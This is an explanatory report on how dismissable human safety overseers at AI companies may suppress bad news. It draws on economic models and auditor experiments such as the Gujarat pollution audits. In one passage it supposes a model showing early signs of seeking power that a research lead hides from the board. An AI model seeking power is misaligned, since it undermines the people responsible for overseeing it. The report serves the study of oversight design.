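# Removable Overseers and the Suppression of Bad News in AI Safety Oversight

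## What it means for a safety overseer to be removable

Companies that build the most capable AI systems employ people to judge whether those systems are dangerous. They test, for example, whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and they report their findings to the executives who decide whether to release it. In this report, an overseer is any person or body whose job is to find and report risks in an organisation's work. Most overseers in AI companies answer, directly or indirectly, to executives who can usually dismiss them and whose plans a bad finding would delay.

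Being removable mainly makes an overseer's good news less reliable. An overseer has little to gain by inventing a danger, so a warning deserves attention whoever employs the overseer. But a report of "no serious risk" has value only if the overseer would have reported a serious risk had there been one. Suppose a company's directors think there is a one in ten chance that a new model is seriously dangerous, and their testers would always spot the danger and never raise a false alarm. If the testers report everything they find, a clean report brings the chance down to zero. If fear for their jobs keeps them quiet half the time, an identical report leaves it at about 5 per cent (0.05 divided by 0.95). If they always keep quiet, it stays at 10 per cent and the directors have learned nothing.

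These cases differ in candor, which means reporting findings fully and in time, including those the recipient does not want to hear. Whether the threat of removal reduces candor is an empirical question. Executives also have honest reasons to want the power to dismiss overseers. A tester may be careless or repeatedly raise unfounded alarms, and a rule that protects good overseers from removal would also protect bad ones.

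### Who the overseers are

The table sets out the usual arrangements in a company. Individual firms depart from them.

| Overseer | Who appoints | Who pays | Who can remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher | A research or safety manager | The company, in salary and shares | Management |
| Head of a preparedness or responsible scaling function | The chief executive or another senior executive | The company, in salary and shares | The same executives |
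| Head of internal audit | The board's audit committee, often together with the chief executive | The company | The audit committee, at least on paper |
| Member of a board safety committee | The board | The company, in directors' fees | The board, or whoever elects the directors |
| Outside evaluator | The company, by contract or invitation | The company, or the evaluator's own donors | The company, by ending the contract or the access |

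Safety researchers are closest to the systems and have the least protection. They may also be testing their own work. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, pointed out that the people who evaluate a model during training often also build it, and that their wish to release it quickly may lead them to play down worrying results, "consciously or not".

Whoever runs the company's programme on catastrophic risks ranks above the researchers. At OpenAI this has been the head of preparedness, a post that Sam Altman, the chief executive, advertised on social media in December 2025 (Fortune, 2025). CIOL's *OpenAI seeks head of preparedness as AI risks move center stage* put the pay at up to $555,000 a year plus equity, a stake in the company that gives its holder an interest in successful launches. An employee who leaves early usually forfeits any equity not yet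 earned, so dismissal can cost much more than a salary.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* describes the company's Responsible Scaling Officer as a designated member of staff. The officer approves decisions to develop or deploy models and receives staff reports of possible breaches, and so is partly an overseer and partly someone an overseer would watch. The policy's governance section does not specify who appoints or dismisses the officer.

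An internal audit function is a company's own unit for checking whether its controls work. It normally answers to the board's audit committee, which supervises auditors and financial reporting and is usually made up of directors who are not executives. Schuett explains that a board would want such a unit because part-time directors depend on executives for information, and executives may tell them what the directors would like to hear. The head of internal audit tells the board how far it can trust the chief risk officer's account of how large the risks are.

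AI companies have been slow to commit to having an executive risk officer or internal audit. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published safety policies of twelve companies against practices from older high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Eight companies scored zero for an executive risk officer, and seven scored zero for internal audit. The scores cover only written commitments, and a company may well have an audit team that its safety policy doesn't mention.

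Board safety committees oversee management but are not always independent of it. When OpenAI's board formed its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 to make recommendations on safety decisions, the directors leading it included the chief executive, Sam Altman (OpenAI, 2024).

Outside evaluators, such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and has been commissioned by both OpenAI and Anthropic, are not company employees, but they still need the company to give them access. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in 2026, says only that OpenAI "may" seek outside input. None of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues examined had committed to letting outside evaluators write their reports without interference, although Anthropic's current policy promises that reviewers of its risk reports may publish criticism if they leave out confidential information. The same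 policy rules out reviewers whose income and reputation depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. Anthropic evidently thinks that the prospect of losing a client can influence an evaluator much as the prospect of losing a job influences an employee.

### The terms on which they serve

An overseer is removable at will if the employer can dismiss them at any time without stating a reason, subject only to general laws such as those against retaliation. Most private-sector jobs in the United States are at will. A manager can tell a safety researcher that the company no longer needs the role, and the researcher has no legal claim unless the real reason was illegal. Retaliation means harming an overseer because of a report, ranging from exclusion from meetings and lost pay to dismissal. It is hard to prove when the employer never had to give a reason.

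For-cause protection means an overseer can be removed only for listed reasons, such as misconduct or neglect of duty. This shifts the burden to whoever wants the overseer removed, who must show that one of those reasons applies. Tenured professors have something close to this protection. A university that dislikes a professor's findings must show that the professor has done something on the list, and publishing unwelcome findings is not on it. The protection depends on how the list is drafted. A list that includes "loss of confidence" gives no protection, because that reason can be claimed against any overseer.

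Members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel that reviews test results and recommends whether to release a model, serve fixed one-year terms. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the chief executive or a delegate appoints the members and the chair and may reappoint them. The membership rules neither list grounds for removing someone before the year ends nor forbid it. The fixed term may protect members less than it seems to, because every year their reappointment depends on the people whose plans they review.

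An overseer's reporting line leads to the person or body the overseer answers to for findings. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* says that OpenAI placed its safety teams under a new vice president of research and safety in July 2026. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, argued that this would involve safety staff earlier and more directly in decisions about models and launches. TNW, a technology news site, reported critics' view that a safety team inside research would have less power to delay or block a product. Both could be right, since safety staff could join decisions earlier and still have less power to stop a launch.

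An overseer may report to one party while another controls their pay or dismissal. A head of internal audit, for instance, may send every finding to the audit committee while the chief executive sets their bonus. An overseer can therefore have legal independence, the protection that written rules give, without actual independence, which is freedom from pressure in practice. In November 2023, for example, OpenAI's directors used their legal power to dismiss Altman. Schuett recounts that directors then had to resign after criticism from staff and a public outcry.

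### Removal without dismissal

Outsiders are more likely to hear about an overseer's dismissal than about other forms of removal, as they did when OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October 2026. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the company and the researchers disagree about the reasons. An executive can also remove an overseer in less visible ways.

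One way to remove an overseer is to reassign them. In July 2024 OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry from his role as head of preparedness, which involved judging the company's risks, to a job working on AI reasoning. It made no public announcement, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*.

A company can also dissolve the team. OpenAI did this in May 2024 with Superalignment, its group for research on controlling AI systems more capable than people, and moved the remaining members into other research, as Fortune (2024) reported. A case from the summer of 2026 is less clear. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team. OpenAI denied disbanding it, but did not dispute that senior staff in existing teams were now responsible for areas such as biological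 and cyber risk. Nobody appears to have lost a job, so a count of dismissals would not include this case.

Such changes are not always attempts to silence someone. TNW also gave the case for splitting up a central risk team: engineers may never read its warnings, and specialists who sit beside the engineers may get more done. Outsiders see the reorganisation but very seldom learn the motive for it.

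Another form of removal is starvation, in which the team keeps its name and its head but loses staff, computing time or early access to models. Testers who receive a model two days before launch can still sign a report, but it will contain little. The last form is non-renewal, which is the simplest to use with advisers and outside evaluators. The organization lets their term or contract run out and doesn't have to explain why.

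### How bad news goes missing

Suppression means any step that keeps a known risk from reaching the people who should decide what to do about it. A superior can withhold a report, but much of it can also come from the overseer, and some can be unintentional.

The earliest form of suppression is leaving a test out of the plan because the team expects an unwelcome answer. Schuett lists evaluations that developers never run as one reason their results may mislead. Skipping a test to avoid finding out is still suppression, even though the overseer then knows of no risk, because it has the same effect on the people who must decide and is easier to deny afterwards.

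Bad news can also go unrecorded. A researcher mentions a worry on a call but leaves it out of the notes, so there is no document for a director to ask for. Staff can soften a finding, changing "the model gave working instructions" to "the model showed some relevant knowledge", or keep the wording but delay the result until after the launch. A manager may also receive a complete finding on time and not pass it on. Schuett imagines an engineer who sees early signs that a model is seeking power, and a research lead who wants to release it anyway and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. If the threat works, the board does not hear about the signs, even though no one has been fired.

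It is hard to measure how often overseers keep quiet, because that requires knowing how many risks they found, and the risks they didn't report are missing from the files. A year without warnings could mean that a company's models are safe or that its testers are afraid. Counting dismissals is also unreliable. Where overseers most fear dismissal, they may never write the report that would get them fired, so the most intimidating employer can have the fewest dismissals. Confidential surveys catch some of this silence, but they will miss testers who have sincerely come to believe that an awkward result did not matter.

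### Why the evidence comes from other institutions

Direct evidence from AI companies comes from a few cases. Most are disputed, and many of the relevant documents are not public. No one can estimate from these cases how much removability changes what overseers report. Other institutions have had removable overseers for much longer.

External auditors check the accounts of companies that choose and pay them. Internal auditors and bank risk officers question the work of colleagues, some of whom influence their careers. Central bank governors set interest rates that governments often want lower, and the laws on when a government may dismiss them differ by country. Official statisticians publish figures on prices and jobs that can embarrass ministers. Inspectors general audit and investigate the US government agencies they work in, and report to both the agency head and Congress. The president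 can remove many of them.

These groups are useful to study because they include many overseers, the rules protecting them vary, and the facts sometimes emerge later, as when accounts that an auditor approved turn out to be false or a bank fails on loans that its risk officer had passed. A researcher can then check whether the overseers who were easier to remove had given less warning. Experiments can test the same question because the experimenter knows from the start what there was to report.

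Central bankers are the least similar to AI safety testers, because they make decisions rather than report findings. Internal auditors and risk officers are the most similar, because they are on a company's payroll and their findings can hold up its business. Even they have an advantage over AI testers, since an auditor can usually check accounts against a written standard, while AI companies, as Schuett notes, do not yet have settled methods for assessing the risks of their models. A softened finding is much easier to pass off as a matter of judgement when experts can honestly disagree about what a test result means.

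## What theory predicts about dismissal and honest reporting

In a simple model, an overseer who finds a serious risk reports it if b is greater than q times L, and otherwise keeps quiet. Here b is the value the overseer places on being heard, q is how much reporting raises the chance of dismissal, and L is the cost of losing the job. We can measure b in money, as the most the overseer would pay to get the finding to the people who decide.

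Suppose dismissal would cost a tester at an AI company $400,000 in forfeited shares and lost pay, and the tester thinks reporting a finding would raise the chance of dismissal from 2 per cent to 12 per cent. The added chance of dismissal, q, is then 0.10, and the loss from dismissal, L, is $400,000, so the expected loss from reporting, q times L, is $40,000. A tester who would give up $50,000 to be heard reports the finding, while a colleague in the same position who would give up only $30,000 keeps quiet.

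A protection can change any of the three terms. For-cause protection lowers q. If it halves q to 0.05, the threshold falls to $20,000 and both testers report. Guaranteed severance pay that halves L has the same effect, and the two together lower the threshold to $10,000. A direct line to directors who can stop a launch raises b, because testers value a report more when somebody may act on it. If testers' values of b range evenly from zero to $100,000, 60 per cent report at a threshold of $40,000 and 80 per cent at $20,000.

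Fear of dismissal suppresses uncertain findings first, and early signs of danger are usually uncertain. A tester who is only half sure that a result is real may put half the usual value on reporting it.

An overseer can also be dismissed for staying silent, so q is the risk of dismissal after reporting minus the risk after silence. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a hidden problem will come to light, and the company then dismisses the responsible tester in 40 per cent of cases. Silence adds 20 percentage points to the original 2 per cent risk of dismissal, for a total of 22 per cent, while reporting still carries a risk of 12 per cent. That makes q negative, and a tester who fears for the job has a reason to speak. Much of the disagreement about removable overseers is about how often silence is riskier than reporting.

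### How much silence tells the directors

The earlier example of a clean report assumed that testers always spot a danger, but real tests miss some. Suppose a new model has a 20 per cent chance of a serious problem, and testers find 90 per cent of serious problems and never raise a false alarm. Out of 1,000 such models, 200 have a serious problem and the testers find 180. If they report 95 per cent of what they find, the directors hear about 171. They get no warning about the other 29 or about the 800 safe models, so a model that draws no warning has a 29 in 829 chance of a serious problem, or 3.5 per cent. If testers report only 40 per cent of what they find, the directors hear about 72, and that chance rises to 128 in 928, or 13.8 per cent.

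| Share of found problems that testers report | Models with a problem but no warning | All models with no warning | Chance of a problem after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 29 | 829 | 3.5% |
| 80% | 56 | 856 | 6.5% |
| 60% | 92 | 892 | 10.3% |
| 40% | 128 | 928 | 13.8% |
| 0% | 200 | 1,000 | 20% |

Better testing does little to make up for low candor. If testers found 99 per cent of problems but reported only 40 per cent of those they found, the chance of a problem when they reported none would be 13.1 per cent, barely less than with weaker testing.

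Directors also cannot know which row of the table applies to their company. If they assume that testers report 95 per cent of problems and the true share is 40 per cent, the risk is about four times what they think. Directors willing to accept a 5 per cent risk would then approve a launch they would have stopped had they known the true share. More suspicious directors can make the opposite mistake and discount the silence of testers who would have reported a problem.

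### Employees who agree with the boss

A superior can want the truth and still not get it. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that employees have a reason to conform to a supervisor's opinion whenever the supervisor judges their work subjectively. The blog post *Why Yes Men* explains the model using a boss who needs to know some number, such as the best value for a design setting. An employee can estimate the number, and working harder makes the estimate more accurate. The boss wants to reward hard work but has only a rougher estimate. If nobody will ever learn more about the true number, the boss can only reward the employee for coming close to the boss's own estimate.

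Judging employees by how closely their reports match the boss's own estimate works well if they have no idea what that estimate is. The boss's estimate is probably near the truth, so the best way to match it is to work hard and report honestly. But employees pick up hints. Suppose a tester's results suggest a 30 per cent chance that a model could help a novice make a weapon, and the tester gathers from a meeting that the research lead would say 10 per cent. The tester will now look most competent by reporting a figure somewhere between the two.

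Prendergast concluded that a firm may do better to drop incentive pay altogether, because employees would then have no reason to shade their reports, although they would also work less hard. The argument does not involve dismissal or threats. But an employer who can dismiss an overseer at will can also judge the overseer subjectively, and the penalty is much larger than a lost bonus. Shading should be worst where nobody can check the answer soon, as is often true of tests for dangerous abilities in AI models.

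Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, disputed the trade-off between effort and honesty by showing that an employer can get both with a well-designed contract, which they called an integrity contract. That weakens Prendergast's claim that incentive pay generally distorts reports. But such a contract is less helpful to an overseer whose superior can decide what counts as good work after seeing the result.

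### Why acting on bad news can discourage it

Overseers sometimes have a stake in the project they judge. *Is no news bad news?* (Levitt and Snyder, 1997) models an employee, the "agent", who works on a project for a manager, the "principal", who cannot see how hard the agent works. Partway through, the agent privately learns the project's chance of success and tells the principal something about it. The principal then decides whether to cancel the project.

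If the principal never does anything that affects a project's outcome, it can get honest warnings without paying the agent extra, because pay depends on the result and the agent gains nothing by lying about the forecast. But if the principal cancels the project, nobody finds out how it would have ended, so the principal loses the only evidence of how hard the agent worked. An agent who earns a bonus only for success would also rather let a failing project continue, since it might still succeed, than report the problem and get nothing.

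Levitt and Snyder's solution is to pay for honest bad news, more than for failure but less than for success. Suppose success brings a bonus of $100,000, failure brings nothing, and a warning that leads to cancellation brings $30,000. An agent who sees a 20 per cent chance of success expects $20,000 from keeping quiet and $30,000 from giving a warning, so the agent gives one. At a 40 per cent chance, keeping quiet is worth $40,000, so the agent does not warn. The agent gives up exactly those projects with less than a 30 per cent chance of success.

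However, paying for bad news makes failure less painful, which weakens the incentive to work hard. The principal therefore does best by promising to let some losing projects continue. If success would earn as much as failure would lose, any project with less than a 50 per cent chance of success loses money on average, but the principal should cancel only those below a lower cutoff, such as the 30 per cent in this example. A principal who cannot make this promise believable will cancel every project below 50 per cent as soon as the warning arrives. The payment for bad news then has to rise to half the success bonus, and the principal may prefer to stop asking for early warnings.

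Letting bad projects run is poor advice for AI safety. In the model, a bad project loses the principal's own money, whereas a dangerous AI system could harm people who never agreed to the arrangement. The point about pay applies better to AI safety. Safety staff who own shares usually gain nothing from a cancelled launch, even if they are protected from dismissal.

Levitt and Snyder thought independent auditors were valuable "precisely because they have no incentive to hide bad news", since they bear no responsibility for what they find. The exception they noted is an auditor who later discovers a mistake in the original audit and would like to hide it. They also observed that a manager may hire a consultant to support the manager's position. Schuett says that testers often help to build the AI model, which makes them closer to the agent in Levitt and Snyder's model than to the independent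 auditor. Even an outside evaluator can become more like the agent after approving a company's earlier AI models.

### Threats and unpredictable responses

Executives may also threaten overseers deliberately. In *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2019) studied a principal who relies on a monitor to report on a misbehaving agent. The agent can threaten to retaliate against the monitor if the principal intervenes. In an AI company, the principal could be the board, the monitor a safety tester and the agent a research lead. The tester privately tells the board whether the lead is hiding a risk. The lead does not see this report but sees whether the board investigates.

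Suppose the board investigates after every warning and at no other time. An investigation then proves that the tester spoke, so the lead can threaten to dismiss the tester if the board investigates. If the threat works, the tester keeps quiet, no investigation follows, and the lead never has to carry out the threat.

Now suppose the board investigates after 60 per cent of warnings and in a random 20 per cent of cases without one. The lead can no longer infer from an investigation that somebody gave a warning. Reporting now raises the chance of an investigation by 40 percentage points instead of 100. If the lead dismisses a tester after one investigation in five, q falls from 0.20 to 0.08.

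This doesn't settle the matter, because b may fall too. A tester gets less from warning a board that acts on warnings less often. The bigger gain is that threats become harder for the lead to sustain. To keep a threat believable, the lead now has to punish testers after random investigations as well, including testers who said nothing. Doing so loses useful staff and attracts attention, so the lead may prefer to stop hiding the risk. Chassang and Padró i Miquel conclude that a principal who responds too readily to reports shuts down the flow of information.

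The drawback of unpredictability is that the board in this example ignores 40 per cent of warnings. A board that investigated every warning could get the same 40-point gap by also investigating 60 per cent of the cases in which nobody had warned it. These routine investigations would be expensive, but they would hide the tester without ignoring a known danger.

A field experiment supports the idea that plausible deniability encourages people to report. For *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (2023), Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues worked with a clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. They write on VoxDev, a development economics site, that they surveyed 2,245 workers about their direct supervisors and randomly assigned the workers to different survey methods. Some workers answered direct questions. For others, the survey automatically recorded a random share of answers as complaints,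 so anyone who saw a complaint could not be sure that the worker had made it. Researchers who know that share can subtract the automatic complaints from the total.

Under direct questioning, 1.5 per cent of garment workers reported physical harassment, 1.8 per cent sexual harassment and 9.9 per cent threatening behaviour. Automatic complaints increased these rates by 290, 271 and 45 per cent, to roughly 5.9, 6.7 and 14.4 per cent. These workers were describing their own treatment, which differs from an overseer's job. One false complaint also does little harm in a survey of thousands, whereas a false warning about biological weapons could delay a launch. In a team of five testers, managers might also guess who had written a genuine warning.

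Waiting for several people to confirm a warning can also backfire. The preliminary paper *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020) models witnesses who risk retaliation. Their reports can become almost uninformative when a court adds up accusations to decide whether a defendant committed at least one offence, and conviction brings a severe punishment. Offenders act so that a witness who has seen an offence has less reason to expect that others have seen one too. If the board acts only on several warnings, a tester might hesitate for a similar reason to report a worrying result that no one else has seen.

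### What dismissal is good for

Rules against dismissal protect bad overseers along with good ones. Bad overseers include careless testers, idle ones who barely test models before approving them, and people so committed to a view about AI that no result would change their recommendation. Directors would have trouble telling these overseers apart from good ones.

Maskin and Tirole (2004), in *The Politician and the Judge*, model both sides together. An official makes one decision in each of two periods. The public leans towards one option each time but may be wrong, while the official knows which option is right. Some officials share the public's interests and others want the opposite. "Politicians" face re-election between the two decisions, while "judges" keep their posts for both periods.

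Suppose the popular option is right 60 per cent of the time, and 70 per cent of officials share the public's interests. Judges, who cannot be removed, do what they prefer, so they make 1.4 right decisions out of two on average. Suppose also that politicians care more about keeping office than about getting their way, and that voters don't learn whether the first decision was right before the election. Every politician then chooses the popular option first and does what they prefer second. They average 0.6 plus 0.7, or 1.3 right decisions, so removable officials do worse than protected ones.

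The result reverses if voters are likely enough to learn the truth before the election. Politicians then choose the right option whatever they want themselves, because voters would punish a mistake. The average rises to 1 + 0.7 = 1.7. If politicians value keeping office three times as much as getting their way, this holds when the chance of voters learning the truth is above one in three, and pandering can return below that.

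Removability also helps a little when officials care less about keeping the post. Such officials act on their own views, and voters can then remove those who seem to want the wrong things. In the same example, without feedback, this raises the average from 1.4 to 1.44.

In Maskin and Tirole's model, voters want the right answer, even if they are mistaken about what it is. A board that wants to avoid disasters is like these voters, but an executive who would rather not hear about a danger is not, because the executive may not want to punish a tester for missing it. Discovering mistakes quickly therefore makes removable overseers more careful only if the person who can dismiss them cares about the mistakes. Who can dismiss an overseer may matter more than whether the overseer can be dismissed at all.

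In the model, removable officials also have a reason to avoid finding things out. Learning the right answer takes effort, and an official who plans to choose the popular option anyway has no use for the answer. Suppose the popular option is right 60 per cent of the time and the effort of learning the truth offsets 30 per cent of the official's gain from choosing well. A judge will make that effort. A politician who shares the public's interests will make it only if they value keeping office at most a quarter as much as choosing well. For a safety tester, the equivalent is leaving out a difficult test whose result could only cause trouble.

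Maskin and Tirole conclude that officials should be hardest to remove when the public knows little about the right answer, when that answer is hard to learn and when mistakes take a long time to show. Much AI safety testing fits that description, although cyberattacks using a new model may show within weeks that its testers missed something. Maskin and Tirole tentatively suggest that governments often protect monitors from removal, but not the people they monitor, because a removable monitor might pander just as the monitored officials do, and so fail to expose them. But they would give protected officials less discretion than elected ones, which makes it easier to defend protecting a tester's right to report than protecting the same tester's power to veto a launch.

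Protection might also lead testers to give unjustified warnings. Suppose that, in the earlier example of 1,000 models, protection raises the share of found problems that testers report from 40 to 95 per cent but also leads them to raise false alarms about 10 per cent of the safe models. The directors then get 171 true warnings instead of 72, but they also get 80 false ones, so nearly a third of warnings are wrong. Whether this is a good exchange depends on how much harm a dangerous launch does compared with delaying a safe one.

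### What executives tell a protected overseer

Safety staff may see confidential information such as unreleased models, security weaknesses and commercial plans, so executives need to trust them. Executives may be willing to show more to staff they can remove quickly after a leak, and may hold important discussions without those they cannot remove.

In Adams and Ferreira's 2007 model of company boards, directors both advise and monitor the chief executive. A chief executive who shares information gets better advice, but also makes it easier for directors to overrule the chief executive's plans. More independent directors are more likely to do so. The chief executive therefore tells them less, and shareholders are sometimes better off with a friendlier board.

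Using the earlier figures, suppose protection raises the share of found problems that testers report from 40 to 95 per cent, but executives respond by showing testers less, so that testers find only 50 per cent of problems instead of 90. If testers then report nothing, the chance of a problem is 11.6 per cent, slightly lower than the 13.8 per cent without protection. Protection makes silence less informative only if testers find fewer than about 38 per cent of problems.

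A company could limit the damage by giving testers the right to access AI models and records. In Adams and Ferreira's model, the chief executive chooses what to disclose. A tester who can run the AI model directly depends less on that kind of choice. Access rights help less with informal knowledge, such as an engineer's suspicion about where the AI model is likely to fail.

### Where the predictions differ

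The models differ on whether removable overseers always report less. The simple rule implies that they do when q is fixed and positive. Maskin and Tirole's model implies that they can do better than protected overseers where mistakes come to light quickly and worse where mistakes take years to show. Researchers could test this in bank lending by comparing risk officers' warnings about loans that fail within months with their warnings about loans that take years to fail, to see whether removability makes more difference for the slow failures.

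Theory is similarly divided on whether a board should promise to act on every warning. The simple rule suggests such a promise would bring more reports, because it raises b. Chassang and Padró i Miquel predict fewer reports if managers can retaliate. Levitt and Snyder predict that honest warnings will become harder to get from people with a stake in the project, but not from outsiders. Comparing reports from builders and outside testers before and after such a promise could help separate these effects.

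Prendergast's argument implies that protection from dismissal will achieve little if the superior still sets pay based on personal impressions. It also implies that overseers will stop conforming to the superior's opinion if they do not know it. An experimenter can test the second prediction by revealing the superior's opinion to only some participants.

Adams and Ferreira's model gives researchers a reason to also measure whether protected overseers attend fewer meetings, receive fewer documents or get less time with an AI model before launch. Without these measures, a drop in warnings from protected overseers could easily be misread, because the overseers might be less candid or executives might be showing them less.

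If the argument about careless and ideological overseers is right, overseers protected from dismissal will be wrong more often when they raise an alarm. Researchers could test this by checking past warnings in cases where the facts later became clear. But when a warning stops a launch, nobody may ever learn whether it was right, which is the same problem Levitt and Snyder raise about cancelled projects.

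## Experiments on who chooses and dismisses the inspector

It is usually hard to learn what an overseer found and left out. Pollution is an exception, because a second inspector can measure the same chimney again. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues used this in a two-year field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They changed who chose and paid the pollution auditors at about half of 473 industrial plants.

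### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

From 1996, Gujarat required plants with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid a private audit firm. The firm's staff visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's smoke and wastewater, and reported to the plant and the state regulator.

The rules were strict on paper. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. But plants could shop around for a lenient auditor, and a reputation for leniency brought in work. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (some $480) for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the experiment, would have cost about 40,000. At that price, auditors were probably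 inventing some readings. The regulator distrusted the reports and gave them little more than a formal review.

Duflo and colleagues put 233 randomly chosen plants on new terms and left the other 240 under the ordinary system. They randomly assigned each plant on the new terms an auditor, whom the plant could not replace, whatever the auditor reported. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 per cent of the readings. In the second year the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat readings earned 52,500 rupees per audit, while the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

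Near the end of the second year, the engineers made the same checks at a sample of plants under the ordinary system. The table compares the two groups using approximate figures from the researchers' estimates.

| | Ordinary system | New terms |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors reported as within the legal limit | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit on the repeat check | 56% | 62% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

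Most of the false readings under the ordinary system were just under the legal limit. For particulates, the dust and soot in chimney smoke, auditors reported 73 per cent of readings as between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. Only 19 per cent of repeat checks fell in that band, and 59 per cent were over the limit. Plants knew when the auditors were coming but not when the engineers were, so some may have run more cleanly on audit days. But emissions vary too much for plants to land in such a narrow band so often, and Duflo and colleagues concluded that auditors were fabricating data. A reading just under the limit was less likely to attract the regulator's attention than one showing a very clean plant.

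Under the ordinary system, a clean report hardly changed the odds that a reading was over the limit. Of all readings, 44 per cent were over the limit. Among those that auditors called legal, the share was still 34 per cent, even assuming that auditors never reported a legal reading as illegal. Under the new terms, the equivalent share of readings called legal was about 8 per cent.

In the second year, 15 of 34 audit firms worked under both sets of terms at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal at a plant the researchers had assigned to it than at a plant that had hired it, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Some misreporting continued under the new terms. Auditors still put 39 per cent of particulate readings in the band just under the limit, compared with 14 per cent in repeat checks.

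### What the plants did next

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution again. Plants on the new terms polluted less than those under the ordinary system, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in waste water, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the ordinary system account for part of the difference, which falls to 0.11 when the highest 1 per cent of readings are capped.

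The worst polluters made nearly all the cuts in pollution, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. This is probably because the regulator rarely punished small violations. It threatened closure or cut off the electricity in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where its own inspectors found a plant slightly over the limit, but in over 70 per cent where a plant was at more than ten times the limit. More honest audits therefore mattered most to the plants with most to fear from the regulator. Similarly, making testers' reports more accurate could have little effect on an AI company's launches if its directors rarely act on what they read.

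Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the new terms cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300, based mostly on uncertain estimates of the harm that pollution does. The regulator went on to require random assignment of auditors in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. 3ie, which helped fund the experiment, says the new rules cited the experiment's findings. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warned that the results might weaken if the people doing the repeat checks began to collude with auditors.

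### Giving the power to someone else

Laboratory experiments can study the power to hire and fire more directly. Mayhew and Pike (2004), in *Does investor selection of auditors enhance auditor independence?*, set up experimental markets in which either managers or investors held that power over auditors. They could directly measure how often auditors violated their independence, which is very difficult in real audits. Moving the power from managers to investors significantly reduced the proportion of violations, and this reduction appeared to increase total economic gains in the market.

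Auditors in the second kind of market could still be dismissed, but by investors instead of managers. Managers usually want a favourable report, while investors want an accurate one. The result is consistent with Maskin and Tirole's model of removable officials. It is better evidence for letting a board control the dismissal of safety staff than for making those staff hard for anyone to dismiss.

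Mayhew, Obermire and Hurley (2018), in *Realigning Auditors' Accountability*, had an independent third party hire auditors instead of managers, and explicitly told the auditors that they were working on behalf of investors. The third party hired at random, so auditors could not win more work by being accurate, but audit quality still rose significantly. It rose further when the third party took past accuracy into account. Evidently, the possibility of losing work can encourage candor if inaccurate auditors are the ones who lose it.

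The first result has two possible causes, because Mayhew and colleagues changed both the hiring and the instructions. Auditors may have been more accurate because managers no longer had power over them, or because they now thought of investors as their clients. A board could easily copy the new instructions by telling testers in writing that they work for the directors. The experiment does not show whether that would help if executives could still dismiss the testers.

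The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires a company's audit committee to hire its external auditor, but managers often remain involved. *Auditor Hiring Control* (2023), a working paper, describes an experiment in which highly experienced auditors saw management as more powerful when it controlled hiring. Surprisingly, auditors who saw management as more powerful were also more willing to challenge it. Perhaps experienced auditors deliberately resist pressure when they notice it. But the link between auditors' perceptions and their willingness to challenge management does not establish that management control makes auditors tougher overall.

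### Being chosen and being paid

In *Selection, Payment, and Information Assessment in Social Audits*, Pensamiento and Valdés tested separately whether inspectors are lenient because the inspected party pays them or because it chooses them. The distinction matters for AI oversight because a company cannot easily stop paying its own safety staff, but it can change who appoints them.

Their participants played firms and auditors for six rounds. Each firm had either good or bad social practices. The auditor saw a sample of plates, some of them damaged, as an imperfect clue to the firm's practices, and then reported the firm as good or bad. A good report earned the firm money. A nonprofit organisation gained money from an accurate report and lost money from a wrong one. The auditor also faced a small risk of a fine for a wrong report.

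In one version of the game, the firms neither chose nor paid their auditors. In a second, the firms paid, but the researchers matched auditors to firms at random. In a third, the firms paid, and one of the two firms in each group chose between two auditors after seeing how often each had given good reports. The auditor it rejected worked for the other firm and had higher costs.

In the first study, auditors gave good reports 74 per cent of the time when firms chose and paid them, 60 per cent when firms only paid them and 64 per cent when firms did neither. Based on the clues alone, the average chance that a firm was good was 54 per cent. Choice and payment together therefore made auditors more lenient, but payment alone didn't.

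A second study halved the extra cost of being rejected. The overall rates were 69, 64 and 62 per cent, differences small enough to be due to chance. But when the clues suggested that a firm was probably bad, chosen auditors still called it good 42 per cent of the time, compared with about 20 per cent for the others. The difference was statistically significant where the clues gave the firm less than a one in three chance of being good. Similarly, a safety tester who hides only the serious findings could have an overall record that looks normal, because if most models are safe, their reports will seldom differ from an honest tester's.

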